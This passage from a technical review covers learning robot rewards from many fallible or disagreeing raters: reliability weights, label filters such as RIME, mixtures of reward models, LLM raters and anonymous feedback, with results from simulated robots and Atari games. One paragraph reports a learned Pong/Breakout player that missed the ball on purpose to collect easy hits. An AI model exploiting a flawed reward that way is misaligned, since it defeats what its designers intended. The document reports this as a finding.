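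The contributions from a rater who guesses cancel out when that rater's α is zero. If α has drifted up to 1, the model gives segment 2 a probability of 0.88, and the two equally likely answers contribute −0.24 and +1.76. Their average, +0.76, pushes α back towards zero.

A negative α makes a reversed rater useful. When such a rater prefers the clip in which the robot drops the cup, the answer counts as evidence against dropping it.

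### Why most of the opinionated raters must be right

The formula contains only the product of α and ΔR, so changing the sign of the reward and of every α leaves all the predictions the same. However, the robot would then pursue the opposite of what the reliable raters want. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if the raters' sets of pairs overlap enough and the largest absolute value of α is 1, the data determine the reward except for an added constant and this simultaneous change of sign.

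The starting point of training determines the sign. The software sets all learned rewards to zero and gives every rater the same small positive α, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit. The direction of that step depends on which side has more raters. After that, α rises for raters who agree with the emerging reward and falls for the others, which strengthens the initial direction.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data without a robot, running each mixture of raters 200 times:

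| Raters | Right direction, rewards start at zero | Right direction, rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Another experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, reversed and guessing raters. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two were equal. Guessers had little effect, so reliable raters need to outnumber reversed ones but can be a minority of the whole group.

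A rater who reversed half their answers at random got an α near zero, and one who reversed a quarter got a slightly positive α. The method only inverts the answers of raters who consistently answer backwards.

### What flipping adds in robot training

In the main policy tests, four simulated raters each judged a separate set of pairs. Three had β = 1, and the fourth either reversed the preference (β = −1) or guessed. The robots were also simulated, and each learning curve was the average of ten runs.

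When the fourth rater gave reversed answers, TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85% success at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE, which pools all the answers, stayed near zero. RIME, which tries to filter out individual bad labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. On a running task, TriTrust earned about 800 points, and the best alternative, RIME, earned at most 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead.

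RIME's struggles aren't surprising, since it wasn't designed for raters who are consistently backwards. It is more informative to compare flipping a reversed rater's answers with ignoring them. The closest test uses groups of five raters on two-legged walking. With two reliable raters and three guessers, the robot earned 263 points after 500 comparisons. Replacing one guesser with a reversed rater raised this to 533. The same swap helped in three of the four groups where it was possible, with an average gain of 98 points across all four, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. There were only five runs per group, but the pattern makes sense because a reversed rater's information is most valuable when the other raters have provided little.

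Hosseini and colleagues needed two additions to the basic formula to get these results. They rescaled the weights so that the largest always had size 1, then reduced the influence of low-weight raters a second time, so that a rater with α = 0.3 has about 9% of the top rater's influence on the reward. In a group with two reliable raters, two guessers and one reversed rater, the robot scored about 550 points with rescaling alone, because the guessers still had too much influence. It scored about 950 with the full method.

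The theorem doesn't cover these robot experiments because no two raters judged the same pair of clips. Only the reward network connected the raters, by applying what it learned from one rater's clips to similar clips judged by another. If one rater saw only handovers and another saw only table-cleaning, there might be little to connect them.

### A weight for each rater or for each answer?

Crowd-BT, a model that Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, represents unreliability differently. Each rater has a fixed probability η of reporting the answer that a Bradley–Terry rater would give, and otherwise reports the opposite:

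$$P_k(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta R) + (1-\eta_k)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\Delta R)\big]$$

Using η for reliability also allows a rater's answers to be trusted (η near 1), ignored (η near ½) or flipped (η near 0). It differs from TriTrust's formula on pairs where one clip is clearly better. If ΔR = 10 and a rater with α = 1 picks the worse clip, TriTrust's formula gives that answer a probability of 0.00005 and a loss of 10, so a single mistaken answer can strongly shift the learned reward. With η = 0.9, the loss for the same answer is only 2.3.

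Hosseini and colleagues tried this formula in their own training loop, and it did worse than TriTrust, levelling off at about 850 points and later falling to about 700. But their simulated raters made fewer mistakes on easier pairs, exactly as TriTrust's formula assumes. Real raters also make mistakes unrelated to difficulty, which could favour the other formula.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) estimates the reliability of each individual answer. Its model, Deep Crowd-BT, replaces the fixed η with the output of a small neural network. The network's inputs are the rater's identity, other raters' answers about the same pair, and the current reward's prediction.

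The extra inputs help because crowd workers often give only a few answers each. Zhang and Kashima simulated 2,500 raters who were right 70% of the time on average and answered at most 20 questions. Even if we knew the correct answers to all 20, we could estimate such a rater's accuracy only to within about 20 percentage points.

The test used stored recordings of four Atari games, with up to ten raters per pair. Deep Crowd-BT led to the best final play in Seaquest and Enduro. In the other two games, majority vote ended up close to Deep Crowd-BT but learned more slowly. Each result comes from three repetitions.

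When Zhang and Kashima removed parts of the model, the effect differed between games. Plain Crowd-BT did slightly better than the full model in Breakout but much worse in Seaquest. They suspect overfitting, but three repetitions on two games are too few to show which inputs are worth having. There is also a risk that a model that judges an answer partly by whether it fits the current reward can dismiss answers that would have corrected that reward.

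### Raters who are good at different things

A single reliability number β for each rater is too simple if reliability depends on the question. A nurse might judge a robot's grip on a patient's arm better than an engineer, who might be better at spotting a motor under strain. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) replaced β with a function of the two segments being compared, so that each rater is accurate in one region of behaviour and close to guessing elsewhere.

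The experiments tested PEBBLE with four simulated specialists on two simulated robots. They compared asking a random specialist with asking the one who had the highest β for each pair, and also varied how the software chose the pairs. The table shows the final reward, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Who answers, and which pairs | Balancing a pole on a cart | Two-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
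| Random rater, pairs the reward models disagree on | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best rater, same rule for pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best rater, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best rater, a mix of the two rules | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the best rater clearly improves results for the walker. For the pole, the runs vary so much that chance could explain a 360-point difference.

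Pairs of similar clips are worth trying because some comparisons fall outside every rater's expertise. If one clip shows contact with a patient and the other shows a straining motor, neither the nurse nor the engineer can compare them reliably. Choosing similar clips keeps each question within one person's field, but the robot learns little from clips that are too alike. That may be why choosing only by similarity did worse than the mix on the pole task.

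These tests gave the software each specialist's β for every pair, so the results show how much knowing β can help but not how to estimate it. Czempin and colleagues worked on the estimation problem in 2025. According to Hosseini and colleagues, that method learns a neural reward and each rater's situation-dependent expertise together, from stored answers about one-step choices. It doesn't allow for reversed raters or train a robot through the full loop, and it relies on a trusted subset of answers to decide which version of the model to keep.

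Letting a rater's reliability vary by situation also adds parameters to estimate. Twenty answers are barely enough to estimate a single reliability value for a rater, let alone one for each kind of situation.

### Whom to ask, and when a noisier rater helps

The methods so far weight each answer after it arrives. A robot could also choose which rater to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable rater is often more informative than asking the most reliable one.

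Suppose the robot already knows that the slow handover is better than the quick one, and assigns equal probability to a gap in return of 0.5 and a gap of 2. An error-free rater will pick the slow handover in either case, so the robot can learn the size of the gap only from a rater who sometimes errs, as in the earlier example of the risky handover.

| Rater's β | Picks the slow handover if the gap is 0.5 | Picks it if the gap is 2 | Expected information, in bits |
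|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 88% | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 99% | almost 100% | 0.003 |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The best rater here has a β of about 2. If the robot didn't yet know which handover was better, a more accurate rater, with a higher β, would be more useful. So a robot should first learn the order of the options from accurate raters, then learn the sizes of the gaps between them from noisier ones.

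Barnett and colleagues simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 raters, whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the software asked the rater whose answer would most reduce its expected error about the reward. This worked better than always asking the most rational rater, asking a random one, or asking one with β = 1. The β of the best rater to ask fell over the 100 steps.

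The software knew every rater's β exactly, and the errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes errors more likely when two options are closer in reward. Mistakes from inattention don't depend on this gap in reward, so they can't be used to estimate its size. A robotics team that can't tell which kind of error its raters make would be safer asking the accurate ones.

Accurate raters may also cost more. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) presents algorithms that choose which rater to ask and when. The algorithms beat their baselines in two simulated applications, recommending research papers and choosing COVID-19 vaccine tests, but neither involved a robot.

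### Combining several language models

Raters can also be language models. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked several copies of GPT-4o to write programs that score a robot's behaviour. The copies received the same instructions, but their programs used different criteria and weights, so they often disagreed.

PrefCLM weights each program's answer by how strongly it favors one segment of the pair over the other. It first divides the two segments' scores by their sum, so that scores of 9 and 1 become 0.9 and 0.1. It then assigns at most 30% of the belief to "can't tell", with less as the scores move apart, and splits the rest between the segments in proportion to their scores. Dempster's rule, a formula for combining uncertain evidence, then multiplies the programs' belief values and discards the contradictory combinations.

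For example, suppose one program scores segment 1 at 0.9 and segment 2 at 0.1, while two others score them at 0.45 and 0.55. A majority vote picks segment 2. Dempster's rule gives segment 1 a belief of 0.82, because the first program's scores are much further apart than the others'.

This helps if decisive programs are usually right, but the rule doesn't check whether they are. The measure of decisiveness is also fragile. Adding 100 to all of a program's scores wouldn't change how it ranks any pair, but scores of 9 and 1 would become 109 and 101, which normalize to 0.52 and 0.48, and the program would lose almost all its influence.

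Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM on six tasks with simulated robots, running each condition five times. On most tasks, 10 copies of GPT-4o did about as well as a scripted rater based on the true reward, and they did better at pressing a button and unlocking a door. Dempster's rule beat majority vote with 3, 10 and 20 copies and with a mixture of three different models. Increasing the number of copies from 1 to 10 improved the results, but increasing it to 20 made almost no further difference. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, which would explain this.

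The researchers also tried keeping only the programs that agreed well enough with a human expert on 15 pairs. This filter clearly helped on the two hardest tasks. It also bases the weights partly on accuracy rather than on decisiveness alone.

In a study with a physical feeding arm, ten people described how they wanted the robot to move and commented three times during training. They rated the resulting behaviour higher than the behaviour produced by a single-model method or an unadjusted policy. But each person received a robot trained on their own comments, so the study tests personalisation and doesn't show how well the models' combined judgement would represent that of a group of people.

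### When the outvoted raters have a different goal

All these ways of estimating reliability from raters' answers assume that one reward is correct. If that's false, raters with a minority goal look unreliable.

When raters have different goals, how unreliable a minority rater looks depends on which pairs they compare. Suppose most raters care about clearance, a few care about speed, and nobody makes mistakes. Everyone agrees on pairs where the faster handover also keeps further away, but the minority is counted as "wrong" on all the others. If the two goals conflict on 30% of pairs, a minority rater appears to have a 30% error rate and gets a log-odds weight of 0.85. At 50% the weight is zero, so the rater's answers are ignored, and at 70% it is −0.85, so they are flipped.

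Chhan and colleagues saw this with a simulated one-legged robot. Eleven simulated raters wanted it to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, runs that did well on one goal tended to do slightly worse on the other, and the spectral method gave the four raters weights of about zero or lower. After 100,000 steps, the robot's better runs were both faster and higher, so the two groups gave the same answers and their weights no longer differed.

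The researchers see the first result as a way to find minorities. With 110 raters in one camp and 40 in the other, software sorted them by their weights without being told there were two groups. Labels computed separately for each camp were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. This worked only at the stage of training when the goals conflicted.

A single weight also can't distinguish a minority who share a different goal from a set of guessers, since both may have weights near zero. Comparing the low-weight raters with each other would help, because two people with the same goal agree nearly always, while two guessers agree half the time. But the agreement might also come from a shared misunderstanding.

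Weighting raters by reliability can change what the robot does if nobody checks for a minority with different preferences. In the earlier example of 100 error-free raters, 60 ranked three behaviours A > B > C and 40 ranked them B > C > A, and the pooled reward favoured B. Judged by the majority's ranking, the 40 are wrong on two of the three pairs, so their log-odds weight is −0.69, which reverses their votes. The weighted labels then rank A first, and the 40 raters' votes for B over C count in favour of C, even though all 100 raters prefer B to C.

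Flipping a rater's answers is riskier still when each rater judges pairs that no one else sees. Suppose a minority rater gets a negative α because they like fast handovers, and is also the only person who saw clips of spilled drinks. Their answers that spilling is bad would then teach the robot that spilling is good. The unreliable raters in Hosseini and colleagues' tests guessed or reversed their answers regardless of the subject. None disagreed with the others on only one kind of question, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

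The same problem can affect skilled raters. Suppose four people can't see the gripper and always choose the faster clip, while a fifth can see when the gripper comes too close. The four always agree with each other, so the fifth appears to be the least reliable. In the opening example, the careful rater stood out only because the careless ones made independent mistakes.

Test questions with known answers can protect a skilled rater. On 20 such questions, someone with a 5% error rate makes one mistake on average, and someone with a 40% error rate makes eight. If we allow up to three mistakes, we misjudge each kind of rater only 1.6% of the time. The known answers also determine the joint sign of the reward and the weights, so the reliable raters no longer need to outnumber the reversed ones. But somebody has to decide which answers are correct, and if the designers include pairs that trade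 clearance against speed, a person in a hurry will fail however carefully they answer. The questions should therefore cover only points on which every legitimate goal agrees, such as not spilling the drink.

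## What can be done when the robot does not know who gave which label?

Weighting raters by reliability requires a record of who gave each answer, which often doesn't exist. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that raters' identities may be unavailable, anonymised or impossible to match reliably to their labels. For example, a household robot with one shared tablet can't tell which family member pressed the button.

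Without rater identities, software can't build up evidence about any one person. One surprising answer may be a slip, but fifty surprising answers out of fifty from the same rater are not. If those answers are mixed without names among thousands of others, they look like separate slips.

### What anonymous answers can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way answers about a single pair of clips show only what share of raters chose each clip. They can't show how much of the disagreement comes from error, from taste, or from people who had no preference but had to choose one.

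Asking people the same question twice, as in the earlier 60/40 example, measures how much of the disagreement is lasting:

$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{one rater's two answers disagree}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here τ is the variance between raters' average answers, where choosing one clip counts as +1 and choosing the other counts as −1. For the 60/40 split, τ is 0 if random error caused the split and 0.96 if differences in taste caused it. A "no preference" button then shows how many people had no preference. Neither remedy requires raters' names, since a temporary code can link two answers from the same session.

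In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues had software decide whether to average out raters' disagreement on a pair, personalise, or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous answers per pair, the software chose about as well as chance. It chose reliably only when it also had repeated answers and answers with a "no preference" option.

Anonymous answers about several pairs can reveal more if we make assumptions about how people answer. In the earlier group of 100 error-free raters, 60% preferred A to B, 60% preferred A to C, and everybody preferred B to C. Because everybody preferred B to C, the only possible rankings are A > B > C, B > A > C and B > C > A. Only the first puts A above B, so 60% of raters hold it. The first two both put A above C, and they also total 60%, so nobody holds the second. The other 40% must rank B > C > A. We can therefore recover both groups from anonymous answers,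 but only by assuming that nobody made an error.

In a simulation with two raters, Dumoulin and colleagues replaced the usual one-rater model with a mixture of two and recovered each rater's preferences from anonymous answers. However, their model assumed the correct number of raters and correctly described how they chose. Most robot methods for anonymous labels only fit one reward and try to limit the damage from bad labels.

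### Limiting what the reward can learn

Xue and colleagues published the best-known method of this kind in 2023. It changes the reward function but leaves the rest of PEBBLE alone:

1. A neural network, the encoder, reads the robot's situation and action. It outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so each input becomes a cloud of possible codes instead of a single code.
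2. The software draws one code from the cloud, and a second network, the decoder, turns it into a reward.
3. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for moving the cloud away from a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Several such models learn side by side. Their rewards are averaged, with more weight on models whose clouds lie further from the fixed Gaussian.

The total loss is

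$$L = L_{\text{comparisons}} + \phi \, D, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

where φ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over inputs. The formula for D covers a one-dimensional code with mean m and standard deviation s, and it is zero when m = 0 and s = 1.

The weight on model i is proportional to exp(Dᵢ). If three models have divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 for some input, their weights are 21%, 21% and 58%. The weighting treats distance from the fixed Gaussian as a sign of confidence, because a model with no information about an input can output the Gaussian without penalty. Distance doesn't indicate accuracy, though, since a model that has fitted a wrong label also moves away from the Gaussian. In the Walker-walk task, this weighting still gave steadier training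 than a plain average, and a single reward model did clearly worse.

The penalty helps because it limits how much the code can record about each input. Recording a feature such as forward speed helps explain thousands of labels, which outweighs the added penalty. To fit a random mistake, the encoder would have to record details peculiar to one clip, which would add to the penalty but help explain only one label. The fixed Gaussian also gives the reward the same reference point after every refit, so the policy has a steadier target.

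Xue and colleagues add that a strong penalty narrows the range of rewards. On a running task, rewards ranged from −0.6 to 0.15 at φ = 1 and from −0.5 to 0 at φ = 100. A narrower range alone wouldn't change which policy is best, so the limit on information is the more convincing explanation.

The best penalty strength tested was φ = 100, although engineers normally keep such a penalty small so that it doesn't outweigh the labels. The return on the running task rose from about 200 at φ = 1 to 400 at φ = 10 and nearly 600 at φ = 100. This is surprising because such a strong penalty might have prevented the model from learning anything. A reward function that ignored its input would have no penalty and a comparison loss of 0.69, the loss for guessing, so at φ = 100 a model can only achieve a lower total loss if its average divergence is below 0.007. The effective strength depends on how the code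 averages the penalty over steps and dimensions, so another team couldn't simply copy the number.

### A hundred fallible raters

For each task, Xue and colleagues generated 100 simulated raters with B-Pref's adjustable faults and drew one at random for each comparison. Each rater had its own settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Rationality, β | 1, 5 or infinity |
| Short-sightedness, γ | between 0.8 and 1 |
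| Mistake rate, ε | between 0 and 20% |
| Threshold for declaring a tie, δ_equal | between 0 and 0.2 |

The robots were simulated too. Three tasks involved locomotion (Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk) and three involved a robot arm (pressing a button, hammering a nail and sweeping an object into a hole). PEBBLE trained by the ideal rater served as the upper bound.

On Walker-walk, PEBBLE earned about 1,000 points with the ideal rater and roughly half that with the group. With the group, the new method scored almost as high as PEBBLE did with the ideal rater. It also came close to PEBBLE's ideal-rater scores on Cheetah-run and on Quadruped-walk, where PEBBLE with the group never learned to walk properly. With the robot arm, it nearly matched the ideal-rater results at pressing and hammering but improved less at sweeping.

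The number of raters mattered on Cheetah-run, the one task where the researchers varied it:

| Raters | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both methods fell short of the ideal rater |
| 10 | The new method clearly beat PEBBLE |
| 100 | The new method's lead was larger still |

The encoder can easily learn one rater's mistakes because they form a consistent pattern, while the penalty can suppress the more varied mistakes of a hundred raters. The first row is weaker evidence than the other two because it depends on a single random draw.

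All 100 raters follow the same true reward, with some noise, so "diverse" in the paper's title means that the raters differ in their errors. Xue and colleagues describe work on people's differing intentions as a separate problem. Nothing in the method would protect a minority with another goal, because the penalty discourages features that explain only a few labels. Kim and colleagues gave simulated users different rewards and used this method as their example of one policy for everybody. It scored below their own small set of policies on all three measures of social welfare.

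The method also needs a lot of labels. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RIME* that it used about 100 times as many as their own experiments, which took 500 to 1,000 comparisons on Walker-walk. At three to five seconds an answer, one person would need between 42 and 139 hours to make 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

### Filtering suspect labels

RIME tries to find the bad labels themselves. It compares each label with the current reward's prediction and calculates the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the reward gave to the rater's answer. It then does one of three things:

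- If the loss is below a moving threshold, it trusts the label.
- If the loss is above 6.9, meaning that p was below 1 in 1,000, it flips the label.
- If the loss is in between, it leaves the label out of that round of training.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The reward then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a wrong answer gets at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least

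$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ = 0.1, for example, any label with a loss below 2.35 must be correct. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted in the previous round and adds a margin that shrinks during training, because a correct label can have a high loss when the behaviour is new. It also trains the reward network on PEBBLE's exploration bonus before any labels arrive, so the filter doesn't start from random predictions.

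Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with simulated robots and a simulated rater whose answers they flipped at random. The table gives their results when 30% of labels were wrong. The middle column shows results for a simpler filter that drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of all labels.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, dropping the worst-fitting labels | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
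| Quadruped-walk (return) | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail (success) | 9% | 38% | 59% |

Runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME's hammering score. Much of the gain comes from simply dropping labels that fit badly, and RIME's refinements matter most on Walker-walk and hammering. More labels were still necessary, as RIME's score on Walker-walk fell from 741 with 1,000 comparisons to 493 with 500.

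In another experiment, five students with no background in robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They gave 100 labels, almost 40% of which disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random, the labels would have carried at most 2.9 bits of information, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. More likely, many of the disagreements were on pairs where the choice hardly mattered, or the students had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the expert's.

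A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained three reward models in a ring, each on the 60% of labels that best fit the previous model's predictions. It also gave the robot one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of a simulated rater's labels flipped, its success rates on three simulated arm tasks were about 40 to 70 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods given the same demonstrations.

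### When the filter is wrong about the rater

These tests spread the errors evenly over all pairs, which makes the errors easy to detect. A wrong label stands out by its high loss when the reward is confident about a pair, but when the reward predicts 50:50, right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on labels with errors that depended on the behaviour shown. In one version, the errors fell on pairs of clips that looked alike and that the reward model could hardly tell apart. RIME's returns were lower with these errors than with the same number of random errors in 9 of 12 tests on three simulated robots. At a 40% error rate on Cheetah-run, the average return was 309 with random errors and practically zero with errors on similar pairs. Methods without a filter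 often did better than RIME. Across the noise types and levels, at least one of three such methods beat it in 94% of cases on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. There were only five runs per condition, but the pattern is concerning because people also find similar clips hard to compare.

Filtering is worse for honest disagreement because it can remove the minority's view entirely. Suppose 95 of 100 people prefer a fast handover, five prefer a slow one, and nobody makes a mistake. The pooled reward gives the slow handover a 5% probability of being preferred. A filter with a 10% cutoff drops the five slow labels. The remaining labels all favor the fast handover, so the next fit pushes that probability towards zero. Once it falls below 1 in 1,000, RIME's flipping rule would count the five labels as votes for the fast handover.

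This filter would keep the labels of a 40-person minority, because the pooled reward gives their answer a probability of 40%. A filter that always keeps the best-fitting 60% of labels, as TREND does, might discard them. If raters split 60:40 on every pair, it would keep only the majority's labels.

A filter can't detect a rater whose labels are consistently reversed either, which is why RIME performed much worse than TriTrust-PBRL in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues.

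### Mixtures of reward models

A model can represent several ways of judging instead of discarding labels that don't fit. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits four reward models, called experts, on top of a shared network. For each segment, a small "router" network assigns weights to the experts, and the reward is the weighted sum of their outputs. A penalty on uneven use of the experts stops the router from relying mostly on one.

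They trained it on real people's labels, using stored recordings of simulated robots. Locomotion scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one.

| Reward model | Locomotion, 100 raters | Robot arm, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one step at a time | 60.7 | 62.7% success |
| Scores one step at a time, with RIME's filter | 67.3 | 62.5% |
| Reads the whole segment | 77.4 | 73.4% |
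| Reads the whole segment, four experts | 84.3 | 74.6% |

PrefMoE beat the filter by 17 points on locomotion, but only 7 of those points came from the mixture. The other 10 came from processing whole segments. On the arm tasks, the mixture added about one point on average and did worse than a single model on two of the five tasks. The filter lowered success on three of the five arm tasks by about 2.5 points each, which is within the spread between runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter removed answers about pairs that were truly ambiguous.

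When extra labels were flipped at random, the filter's score fell the least. It lost 2.5 points for each additional 10% of flipped labels, compared with 3.4 for the mixture and 6.8 for the single whole-segment model. PrefMoE, the mixture, still had the highest score throughout because it started so far ahead.

In another test, the same number of comparisons came from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. With 10 people, the mixture and the single whole-segment model did about equally well. As the group grew, the single model's score fell sharply, while the mixture's score hardly changed. This is better evidence about real disagreement than a simulation with one true reward.

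An expert in PrefMoE doesn't necessarily represent a group of people, because the router's input includes the robot's behaviour but not the rater's identity. Two people who disagree about the same pair therefore get the same mixture of experts and the same predicted answer. PrefMoE can score one kind of movement by its smoothness and another by its speed, but it still gives each segment a single score. Some of its gain may also come from its larger size.

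Even if the training labels are anonymous, a robot that serves people with different tastes needs information about the person it is serving. P3L, a method proposed by Kalra and colleagues, turns each segment into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected segment's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary and treats each direction, and its opposite, as a possible taste. A new user's answers to a few comparisons determine how much weight each taste gets in that user's reward. In simulated control tasks, P3L predicted new users' choices more accurately than an earlier method that needs raters' identities.

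The anonymous labels may contribute less to these directions than they seem to. Reversing an answer changes the sign of the difference between two recordings, but not how much that difference adds to the variance around zero. The labels therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which is close to zero when the crowd's tastes balance out. In that case, the crowd's recordings show how behaviour can vary, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new user's own answers.

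## How do groups of real people compare with the ideal rater?

Policies trained on people's comparisons usually score somewhat lower than policies trained on the ideal rater's, though they score higher on a few tasks. These experiments use simulated robots or video games because the ideal rater computes its answers from a true reward. A true reward is rarely available for physical robots, so studies of how people judge them must use other standards.

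### People and programs, 2017 to 2023

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared people with the ideal rater on eight simulated robotics tasks, as well as on the Atari games. For each robotics task, people answered 700 questions, and the ideal rater answered 350, 700 or 1,400 in separate runs. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the ideal rater.

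People did clearly better than the ideal rater with a simulated robot called Ant. They had instructions to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, which turned out to be useful for the robot to learn early. People's preferences also helped in Enduro, a racing game in which a beginner almost never overtakes another car and so learns little from the score. People favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the player trained on their answers beat one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the true reward. In Qbert, however, the player trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

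These results are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while each result for the ideal rater is an average of three or five runs. A member of the research team answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks. On a third task, one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule, and the robot's progress became irregular.

The 2018 paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* examined why people's answers might do worse than the ideal rater's. The researchers started each player with human demonstrations, then collected up to 6,800 comparisons per game from either contractors or the ideal rater. The two kinds of rater led to similar play in most of the nine games, but the contractors' answers led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and to better play only in Beamrider.

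The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. To isolate the effect of such mistakes, the researchers added errors to the ideal rater's labels. At the contractors' error rates, this made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. The poor results in Breakout and Pong therefore came from the contractors' preferences rather than their mistakes. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball on purpose and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised dying, which the true reward doesn't, and the player became passive.

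The contractors were trying to help in all three games. They tended to prefer clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Encouraging partial progress worked in Enduro in 2017 but failed here, so people's hints can raise or lower a score.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ruled out careless raters by judging three-second clips of simulated robots themselves. They still disagreed with the ideal rater at rates they call "quite high". In one pair, the ideal rater preferred the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to its goal, although the robot had flipped over, while the human rater chose the other clip.

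They then fitted three kinds of reward model to each set of labels. The simplest scores one step at a time, as most methods do. A recurrent network also uses earlier steps. The Preference Transformer does too, and it learns how much each step should count, so a fall can outweigh the rest of a clip. Locomotion scores again run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

| Reward model | Locomotion, ideal rater | Locomotion, human raters | Robot arm, ideal rater | Robot arm, human raters |
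|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 79.6 | 62.4 | 77.3% success | 72.8% |
| Recurrent network | 85.6 | 71.0 | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 | 77.6% | 74.7% |

On locomotion, the recurrent network did best with the ideal rater's labels, but the Preference Transformer beat it by 13 points with human labels. Testing only with the ideal rater can therefore mislead researchers about which method is better, as well as about how well a method works. The size of the effect is uncertain, because about three-quarters of the simplest model's 17-point drop comes from one of the four locomotion datasets, where that model's runs varied widely. But in the PrefMoE tests, whole-segment models also did much better than one-step models on labels from 100 people.

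Kim and colleagues also tested the models on maze tasks, which the table omits. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reused some of the same human labels but left out the mazes because of a serious bug in that environment's code.

### Fifty people for every pair

A handful of raters, some of them the researchers, can't tell us much about a large group. For the 2024 study with 50 answers per pair, Metcalf and colleagues recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries. The recruits gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each, though one person gave 1,897.

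The three tasks were to make Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, stand, walk and run. Each person read a short description of success, then chose which of two clips was the better example, or answered that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label. If that answer was "cannot tell", the researchers discarded the pair. They gave the learning software 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last after 190,000 training steps. Training then continued to 500,000 steps without further feedback. The ideal rater followed the same schedule, and each condition had ten runs.

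The table shows normalised returns, averaged over each part of training.

| Training steps | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Ideal rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Ideal rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Until the last round of feedback, the crowd's policies and the ideal rater's performed about equally well. After that round, the ideal rater's policies performed better on every task. The gap was widest for standing, where the crowd's policies hardly improved, and much smaller for walking and running.

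### Why the crowd did better at first

In the first round, all the raters saw the same clips of an untrained robot, so the researchers could compare the labels directly. They fitted a reward to each set of labels from that round and trained for another 20,000 steps. The crowd's policies scored higher on all three tasks:

| Task | Crowd | Ideal rater | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
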